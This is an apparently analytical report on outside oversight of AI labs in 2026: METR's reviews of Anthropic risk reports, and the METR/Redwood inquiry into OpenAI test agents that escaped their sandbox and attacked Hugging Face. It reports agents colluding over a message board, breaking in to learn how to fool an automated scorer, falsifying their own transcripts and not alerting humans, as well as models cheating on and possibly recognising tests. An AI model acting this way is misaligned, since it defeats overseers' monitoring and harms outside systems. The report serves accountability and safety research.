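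For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received the full risk report, a critique by an internal Anthropic team and sample data from earlier tests. It also asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist by confirming or denying a list of statements, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability. The answers are confidential, but METR asked Anthropic to let Anthropic employees read them. To check for misrepresentation, METR also sought interviews with staff who had not seen the answers. It completed only one interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

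The checklist exposed a mistake in Anthropic's account of how it trained Opus 4. Anthropic had argued that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so a harmful plan would probably show up in the text it writes before answering. That argument is weaker if training penalised the model for writing such thoughts down, because it may have learned to leave them out. Anthropic first told METR that the amount of such training was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

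METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from an earlier model to Opus 4. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. Anthropic redacted these estimates from the public report, along with details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR considered the redactions appropriate, but said that these, and no others, affected its assessment. Readers therefore had to trust METR's account of figures it had taken from Anthropic.

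METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main reservation was that Opus 4 might act on bad motives without stating them in its written reasoning, though METR thought this unlikely in a model with such limited abilities. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. Anthropic addressed many of them before publication, so the published version listed only 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new.

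### Opus 4.6, March 2026

Anthropic made the same claim about a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied a draft of its internal critique and the five passages it had redacted from the public version of the report, and answered more than two dozen questions.

Some of Anthropic's answers led METR to drop an objection, while others had less clear implications. For example, one of Anthropic's tests measured how well the model could carry out a harmful side task without being noticed. Anthropic privately told METR that the test had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than the report stated. METR became slightly less worried about the model, but thought it slightly more likely that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

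METR had two main objections. The first was that Opus 4.6 might recognise Anthropic's artificial test scenarios and behave well in them. The second was that METR had seen the model misbehave in ways that Anthropic's assessment had missed. In one set of METR's own tests, Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs, compared with 5 for its predecessor, though METR had not run or checked the two models' tests in the same way. The misbehaviour was fairly mild, but an assessment that missed it might also have missed something worse. METR therefore marked itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment.

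The second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of the limits of the model's abilities. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but said it was confident partly because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. That record is reassuring only if people notice incidents when they happen. In August 2026, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a test in January, before METR began its review. The access occurred before the model's release, so it doesn't contradict METR's statement, but it does show that a serious incident can go unnoticed for months.

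Anthropic revised its report after seeing a draft of METR's review. METR's review of the revised version no longer lists two significant and six minor issues from the draft. One of these concerned Anthropic's claim that its usual training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals. METR had objected that Anthropic mainly considered one stage of training, although such goals could also arise in other stages. After the revision, METR moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on this claim, but both main objections remained.

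### The survey of 16 employees, May 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 also considered what would happen if a model could do scientific research by itself. Such a model could speed up dangerous work, including the development of still more capable AI. Anthropic's argument had four steps:

1. None of the 16 employees surveyed believed that Opus 4.6 could be turned into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.
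2. Opus 4.6 therefore cannot fully automate AI research, and isn't very close to doing so.
3. AI research is the field that Anthropic understands best, and it serves as an early indicator for other fields.
4. It is therefore very unlikely that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in some field.

Anthropic relied so heavily on the survey because Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of its tests of independent work, so the tests could no longer show what the model could not do. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, a summary of its follow-up conversations with staff, an internal review and some results from its monitoring for signs of faster research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) finds problems at every stage of Anthropic's argument.

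The lowest probability that employees could choose was "<50%", so the survey couldn't establish that the risk was very low. Anthropic would have obtained the same result if all 16 had privately put the chance at 40 per cent. METR suggested adding an option such as "less than 1 per cent", or letting people write in any figure.

Five employees initially answered differently. Three said a replacement was likely within three months, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Following up with only these five could bias the result even if Anthropic pressured no one, because nobody checked whether any of the other 11 had also misunderstood the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had received only summaries of the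 conversations.

One of the five never directly gave the answer Anthropic needed. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted them among those who didn't believe the model met the threshold. In fact, 15 employees put the chance below 50 per cent and one gave no direct answer.

The wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told staff at the start of the survey that it was one of the company's main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher danger level. The crucial question appeared in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR doubted that even a neutral survey would have produced accurate estimates, because its own experiments with programmers had made it sceptical of people's judgements about how AI affects their work.

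Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in the later steps of the argument. Anthropic did not explicitly argue that AI would automate AI research before it automated dangerous work in fields such as biology. METR thought this claim was probably true but did not investigate it for lack of expertise. Dangerous acceleration also does not require full automation. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analysed the results, research could advance much faster even if people still chose its direction.

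METR judged the evidence in Anthropic's report "inadequate to establish" the report's conclusion, and said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had no other information. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests suggested this and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of science.

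Anthropic's known response was limited. METR expected it to correct the survey count and to add that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the model's tools. METR wrote an updated review that assumed both changes, which removed one significant and one minor issue and left four significant ones. It advised readers to rely on the original review, which described the report as Anthropic first published it. By the time the reviews appeared on 8 May, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the reviews covered.

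### Two reviews of the August 2026 report

Anthropic's next report, the August *Risk Report* (2026), raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low" but was less confident in it.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed the first of these ratings in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. They called their review "relatively lightweight" because they had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge the reasoning but could not check the records and test data behind it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarized that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

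METR had much more information when it reviewed the rating for automated research. From mid-August to late October, it studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. This work was separate from that of the evaluators who joined the company in October. METR then published a review of Anthropic's argument and its own assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated 5 November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

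Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes that threshold as the point at which AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Compared with the question of whether a model could replace a junior researcher, this threshold comes closer to the partial automation METR had worried about in May. The August report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among its changes, but it isn't clear whether METR's criticism contributed to the update.

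For its own assessment, which didn't depend on Anthropic's argument, METR plotted Anthropic's benchmark scores over time, including those of three internal models better than any the public had seen. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that the scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. It ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the cause.

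An independent assessment can still depend on the client's data. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* lists METR's own caveats. The speed-up might be limited to well-defined tasks that a computer can mark, and if Anthropic had understated its earlier progress, the recent gains would look too large. METR also interviewed and informally polled staff, and users of the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. These estimates deserve the same scepticism that METR showed towards the survey of 16.

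### What Anthropic could remove

In these reviews, Anthropic could withhold information by redacting its own report before publication, and it also had some control over what METR published. In the early reviews, METR's non-disclosure agreement gave Anthropic this control, and the terms varied.

| METR's review | Anthropic's control over the text | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Checked it for confidential information | Nothing |
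| March 2026 | Could redact or veto it | METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less |
| May 2026 | Could redact or veto it | Nothing |
| 20 October 2026 | Could redact or veto it | Nothing |
| 5 November 2026 | Could redact non-public information | METR describes any redactions important to its conclusions |

In March and May, Anthropic let METR tell the public that a review was under way. If METR had announced a review and then published nothing, readers would have known that a result existed and could have drawn their own conclusions. The permission made the veto riskier to use, but only if METR announced the review and people remembered the announcement.

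METR also publishes a redaction summary statement, in which it tells readers whether the client removed anything and whether the removals mattered to the conclusions. This statement is a useful substitute for the missing text if readers trust METR's judgement of what matters. In its first two reviews, METR also considered whether Anthropic's stated reasons for redacting its own reports were true and whether secrecy was worth the loss to the public. In March, for example, it found that one passage Anthropic had labelled as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property.

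Redactions became a bigger problem as METR saw more information. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic removed most of METR's reasoning for the 80 per cent estimate, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help competitors and could show others how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, but because of the redactions the public has to take the most important number in the assessment largely on trust.

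### Four companies in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and information about how it used and monitored AI.

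METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which non-public facts METR could use, and METR wrote the public report from what remained. The companies could not approve or veto the public report, but they saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments. METR staff have also attacked companies' internal monitoring systems to look for weaknesses, and METR drew on one such exercise here.

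METR concluded that agents in early 2026 could plausibly start small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them hard to shut down. In its redaction statement, METR said that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. It acknowledged that this was a subjective judgement, and that the companies had removed some interesting supporting details without a note in the text.

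Pooling the companies' information protects confidentiality because METR can report a problem without naming the company that has it. Suppose one of the four failed to monitor half of its agents' work. METR could tell policymakers that "at least one company" had this problem without showing attackers which one to target. But readers who knew nothing else would suspect all four equally, so the three careful companies would share the blame with the careless one, and no company would have to answer for the finding.

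The three careful companies could clear themselves by publishing their own monitoring records, but if all three did, everyone would know which company was the fourth. METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Its confidentiality rules also tell staff to base comments about developers only on public information, so they can't casually name the companies.

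Until companies approved the use of their information, they could also leave the project without METR telling anyone. Readers know that four companies stayed, but they can't distinguish a company that left from one that never joined. This is the same problem as in Dye's model of disclosure, where outsiders can't tell whether a silent client has bad results or none. METR acknowledged that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, and that its need for good relationships with the companies had influenced the terms. Fewer companies might have taken part under stricter terms.

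### What published disagreement can achieve

METR's clearest influence came before publication, while Anthropic could still edit its reports. The edits corrected facts, supplied missing reasons and narrowed some claims. These changes help readers, but they don't necessarily make a model safer. Adding the word "modest" to a sentence about a survey, for example, takes almost no work. In March, METR recommended that Anthropic extend its monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10 per cent of use to nearly all of it. That would take much more work, and METR couldn't require Anthropic to do it.

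There is some evidence that METR's reviews influenced Anthropic's conduct. METR advised Anthropic to avoid unnecessary training pressure on its models' written reasoning. By the time METR finished the pilot review, Anthropic had suggested steps towards this for future models, which METR called promising. But another concern remained unresolved after METR published it. In October 2025, METR described the possibility that models might recognise tests as a significant issue, and this was part of its main disagreement again in March 2026.

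Preparing evidence for a reviewer can also lead a company to find incidents it had missed. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explains how it found the January incident involving Opus 4.6. It had searched about 141,000 test records for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and found three. In August, while gathering records METR had requested, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found no others as serious.

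Critics think this falls far short of oversight. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and close social ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a building with some of them. Despite these ties, METR published criticism in its May and November reviews. But it agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating every time, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the ratings were right or METR gave Anthropic the benefit of the doubt.

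The disagreement in November matters more in practice than the earlier ones. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to have stronger protection against theft and fuller monitoring of its AI development in place by the time it reaches the threshold. If METR is right that Anthropic may already have crossed it, those measures may be overdue. In a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the review, writing that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its safety policy, and announce new security measures.

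METR's review therefore put pressure on Anthropic to explain itself, but Anthropic still decides whether it has crossed its own threshold. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could have requested an external review of the August report. The trust had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*, and he urged it to request one next time.

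## Six days at OpenAI: the investigation of the Hugging Face attack

METR's reviews of Anthropic started from an argument the company had already written. In the summer of 2026, METR took on a different job at OpenAI, which was still working out what had gone wrong in the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It tested tens of thousands of AI agents, which are models that run programs and work through a task on their own, with problems from ExploitGym, where a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. But from 8 July some of them exploited a flaw in Artifactory, the program that supplied them with software packages, and got online. They found exposed login credentials, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and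 datasets. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, traced it to its agents the next day and disclosed this on 21 July.

### The terms of the inquiry

OpenAI then let three outsiders study the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, and describe the terms in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

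On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions for the team to investigate: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. It is useful, but its answer could shift some of the blame from the models to the test.

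OpenAI also set the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July. Press reports usually describe it as a single week, which is nearly right in practice because the team saw only one transcript from before 7 July. The agreement did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had gone, whether the company's own investigation and planned remedies were adequate, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

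The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could request data and interview staff, and they spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They could not use the model that was mainly responsible, an unreleased research model that supplied about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack, with GPT-5.6 Sol supplying the rest. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators could not rerun the model under slightly different conditions to see what had triggered its behaviour.

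As usual, METR took no fee but accepted free use of the company's models, worth roughly $400,000 in this case.

The team was free to give a general description of the engagement's scope and terms, but OpenAI could remove any other information that wasn't already public. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the team made some changes in response. METR states at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

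### What the agents were after

The agents had found one another through Artifactory, where they could create folders and see each other's. On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task put a request for help in a folder's name. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were writing to each other this way. By 13 July about 1,200 had used this message board and had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

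In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI said the models broke in "to obtain test solutions" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). The investigators found that the agents already had the solutions.

To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent submits a secret string, called a flag, as proof that it has broken into the target. Soon after the board started, one agent worked out that the flags probably came from a published formula with its default setting. Another extracted a real flag and confirmed that it matched. From then on the agents could calculate the flag for any task. But they had inferred from the ExploitGym paper that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag by the wrong route. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that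 they could fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not switched on any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they calculated.

The order of events supports this account. METR and Redwood told Forlini (2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*) that the agents could calculate flags within hours of finding each other. But the agents didn't find working Hugging Face credentials until 10 July. This evidence doesn't rely on the agents' stated reasons. OpenAI's own report, published the same day as the outsiders', still mentions solutions among the things the agents expected to find at Hugging Face, so the two accounts may differ more in emphasis than in fact.

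Storing the answers where no agent could reach them would have made no difference here, because the agents were not after the answers. It might have helped more to remove the impossible tasks, which the test designers estimate make up 30 to 40 per cent of ExploitGym.

The team also found that, of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent joined it soon afterwards. Many did so despite noting in their reasoning that it was outside their task or unethical. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none that had tried.

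### How each visit filled gaps in the data

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, which ended on the night of 31 July. It first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions, and a partial copy of the message board. On request, it supplied about 200 more transcripts and a full copy of the board, which arrived late on the last day. In the draft they sent to OpenAI on 1 August, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

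OpenAI invited them back. Before returning, they proposed using a much broader set of data, but offered to go ahead without it as long as they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to go ahead without the broader set, because assembling it would have taken substantially longer.

On the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the team estimated how much activity was missing from its transcripts. It drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the team could find the agents that wrote only three of them. With a sample of 15, the true share of attack messages that could be traced might be anywhere between about 4 and 48 per cent, so most of the activity was probably missing. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and put the share at roughly 30 per cent.

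OpenAI then gathered a more complete set of transcripts and invited the team back for 15 and 16 August. It had picked the earlier transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, but this time it searched for the name of the message board, which returned 1,196 transcripts. An outsider can check this plain text search more easily, and it also captures agents that used the board without attacking anyone. The investigators again sampled 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that produced them, and nearly all the others to a likely author. Some transcripts had lost a little of their content, so METR estimates that it ended up with slightly more than 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

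The extra data changed the findings. A report written after the first visit would have been much less complete, and wrong in places. The team did not discover until the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. It also learned that "PHASEONE", which it had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent that had organised hundreds of others. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Cotra said the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days.

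A client may therefore grant more access than it first offers. The investigators had leverage because OpenAI would otherwise have had to publish alongside a report that openly described how much of the evidence was missing. METR credits OpenAI's willingness to share, and both explanations may be true. But the negotiation produced only more evidence on the same seven questions. OpenAI did not extend the dates or add its safeguards to the scope.

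### Transcripts that the agents had falsified

An auditor usually worries that the client has altered the records. At OpenAI the agents under investigation had altered some of them too.

An agent runs commands through tool calls, and the system records each command and its result in the transcript. On 9 July an agent announced that it could insert false text at the start of a result. Two days later another agent found a way to suppress the real result. Within hours others could replace the command itself, so the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. In one test the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST".

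The team found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of its roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7 per cent. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests. Setting up the trick took steps that were visible in the transcript, and the trick couldn't erase anything already recorded. The agents also seemed to be trying mainly to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

The true number is probably higher. The search missed several cases that the investigators found by other means, including one by the agent that had started the message board. A perfect falsification would leave no trace. METR thinks it unlikely that any occurred, because it would expect to also see attempts of intermediate skill, between the crude tests and a perfect falsification, and it saw none. This is reasonable, though a skilled agent could have gone straight from testing the method to using it well.

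The copy of the message board has a similar weakness, because agents could have deleted messages before OpenAI made the copy on 20 July. By 19 July, they had gained administrator rights on the computers that ran Artifactory. The investigators saw agents try and fail to delete messages earlier in the month, but had no transcripts from the days when deleting them would have been easiest.

The team had to accept OpenAI's attestation that it had not redacted the transcripts, that it had wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, and that nothing critical to the incident had happened between 26 June and 6 July. The team noticed no sign of redaction. It could check a few points against Hugging Face's own published timeline. For example, OpenAI's records and the timeline both show that the agents lost access on 13 July.

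### OpenAI's model as the reader

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. If the average was two million, the full set would hold 2.6 billion tokens, or about two billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need around 65 years to read it. The investigators had six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating.

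These analysis agents made mistakes that the team sometimes took a long time to notice. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than three people could check in the time they had.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked a second analysis agent to look again, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since the other agents on the board had approved the plan. "It was very credulous", Wijk told The Indian Express. The investigators also could not rule out that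 GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them, although they saw no instance of it.

The findings depend to different degrees on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of the transcripts. The count of 70,000 messages on the board is fairly reliable because simple text patterns identified them. The figure of 700 attackers comes from the model's judgement of each transcript. The conclusion that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is the least reliable, because a lenient or dishonest model would have produced the same result.

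A different model might have been a better choice. Sending the transcripts to a competitor's model would have exposed OpenAI's secrets, but OpenAI could have run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers to double-check a sample of GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts. Hugging Face ran one such model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers when commercial models refused to analyse the attack, as Willison describes. A second model would have made mistakes too, but they would have been less likely to be the same as Sol's.

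### Thirty excerpts and a footnote

The private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property. The investigators chose which thirty to keep, paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. They left out one passage, about whether a falsified result would fool the scorer, because they were too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it. The agents wrote in a private jargon that even the investigators found hard to follow, and readers can check the investigators' interpretation against the agents' own words in only a minority of cases.

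METR acknowledges in a footnote that it needed good relationships with AI companies and worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. It says these concerns "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", but that it stands by its substantive claims and conclusions.

The worry about discouraging other companies differs from self-interest, since the public would also lose if developers stopped inviting investigators. But both give investigators a reason to be lenient, as the hope of being rehired did for auditors in Gujarat. The two organisations also had other work at stake, because they were running a separate review inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

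The footnote doesn't identify the affected passages, so readers can't correct for the effect. An omitted finding could matter much more than a softened adjective. METR's redaction statement covers what OpenAI removed, but not what the team chose to leave out. One remedy would be to deposit the first full draft with a third party, such as a government institute, which could later tell the public whether the changes had altered the meaning.

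### Was the inquiry independent?

Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, was one of the inquiry's sharpest critics, even though Redwood's chief scientist had been on the team. He told The Indian Express that the inquiry had covered a small part of what happened and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure, much of which happened after 13 July, probably revealed more about how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the cause.

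OpenAI's report contains an example of what the terms of the outside investigation excluded. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. This happened within the dates OpenAI had set for the METR and Redwood team, but the team had no mandate to examine the company's response. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the episode, and it hired the security firm CrowdStrike, among other advisers, to validate key findings. But the METR and Redwood team did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

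Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, objected to the secrecy. She pointed out that outside experts get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have intellectual property to protect. In November, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cited the six days and the reliance on AI readers as reasons to call the inquiry "not exactly a complete study". (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, as has the New York Times.)

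OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers in and supported publishing their report, and that it would use what it had learned to better support future investigations. METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. It stressed that OpenAI had let outsiders in while its own investigation was still under way, answered questions freely and shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts.

The critics are right that OpenAI controlled the inquiry. It chose the dates, had final say over the questions, held the evidence and could cut the text. But the outside team still reached independent conclusions, corrected the public account of the motive and supplied some facts that OpenAI had left out. Forlini noticed that OpenAI's report omits the instructions it gave the agents, while the outside team describes the central one, to use only the intended flaw. The inquiry provides good evidence about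 what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but almost no evidence about whether OpenAI had the problem under control.

### What METR had asked for

METR had published its own plan for such inquiries on 28 July, the day before it signed the agreement. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the plan, under which companies would keep a log of cases in which agents acted against the intentions of their developers or users. Independent researchers would lead a deeper investigation of the most serious cases, or at least review it in depth. They would establish what the agent did, then trace the behaviour to the training that produced it. In the most thorough version, they would retrain models with parts of the training data removed to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

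| What METR proposed in July | What the team had in August |
|---|---|
| Use of every model involved, to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts | Slightly over 90 per cent of activity on the board from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Outside the scope |
| A judgement on whether the remedies address the cause | Outside the scope |
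| Weeks or months | Six days on the premises |

METR had allowed for narrower first investigations that would quickly give the public basic facts. The August report, published 36 days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, fits that description. However, a company can stop after the first stage, once public interest has faded.

### How the United States investigates air crashes

The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency, investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States. It doesn't need an airline's invitation, and it sets the scope of its inquiry. It can enter the accident site, take wreckage and records, order tests and compel witnesses to testify. It typically publishes a preliminary report within about a month and a full one a year or more later.

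The Board still lets the airline and the manufacturer join an investigation as "parties", because their engineers know the aircraft best. The parties help collect facts and may propose conclusions, but they take no part in the Board's analysis and cannot edit its findings. Under a similar arrangement, OpenAI's researchers could have explained the data to METR as they did in August, without OpenAI choosing the questions or cutting the report.

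The law also deals with some of the reasons companies give for secrecy. Lawyers can't use the Board's report as evidence in a suit for damages. The public never hears cockpit recordings, but the Board publishes the parts of the transcript it considers relevant. This resembles OpenAI's limit on raw reasoning, except that the Board, as the investigator, decides how much to release.

The Board can recommend fixes but not order them. The aviation regulator decides whether to make them compulsory. An AI board with the same powers could have forced OpenAI to open its records from May to late July, but not to change how it trained or contained its models. It would also need to hear about incidents. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic member of Congress, complained to The Indian Express that AI companies still report them voluntarily.

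Aviation has another advantage that would be easier to copy. Regulators specify what a flight recorder must store, and manufacturers build it to survive a crash. OpenAI's transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the team estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to check a clock. Some records were on systems the agents could reach. A developer could instead send a timestamped copy of every command to a separate computer that accepts new entries but allows no deletions. The developer would have to record each command as it was executed, because copying a transcript would also copy any falsified entries.

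## Evaluators placed inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR and Redwood began their inquiry after the Hugging Face attack was over and spent only six days at OpenAI. An embedded evaluator, by contrast, is an outside reviewer who works inside a developer for weeks or months with access to internal material, and so may notice a problem before it causes harm. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in such evaluators, in an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise the same day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed the idea but warned against letting a handful of organisations control the oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

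On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, as NPR reported. This promise is weaker than Amodei's and Altman's, because an outside firm can assess safety practices without working inside the company. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) noted that nobody had settled who would fund the evaluators, how much they would see or who they would report to.

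### A first trial at OpenAI

OpenAI had already tried embedding evaluators on a small scale. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents and question some technical staff. The Straits Times reported that they had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI devices that "never left the premises". They found several ways for agents to avoid monitoring or exceed their permissions. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

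OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators weren't free to disclose the redactions. The trial seems to have changed OpenAI's safeguards without giving outsiders much information about how good they are.

### Terms at the two companies

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The table compares their main terms. Its sources are Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a Reuters report that CNA published as *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and the OpenAI and Apollo Research announcements that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes on his blog, thezvi.

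| Term | METR at Anthropic | Four pilots at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, code, data, records and staff, depending on the project |
| Exclusions | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Internal chat; limits on which staff evaluators may question |
| Duration | From October 2026 | Apollo four months; Transluce six weeks |
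| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Set topics for each evaluator |
| Funding | METR's own money | METR takes no payment from AI companies |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo will publish two reports; Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Redaction | Only in narrow categories fixed beforehand | Apollo: confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

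### What METR can see and publish at Anthropic

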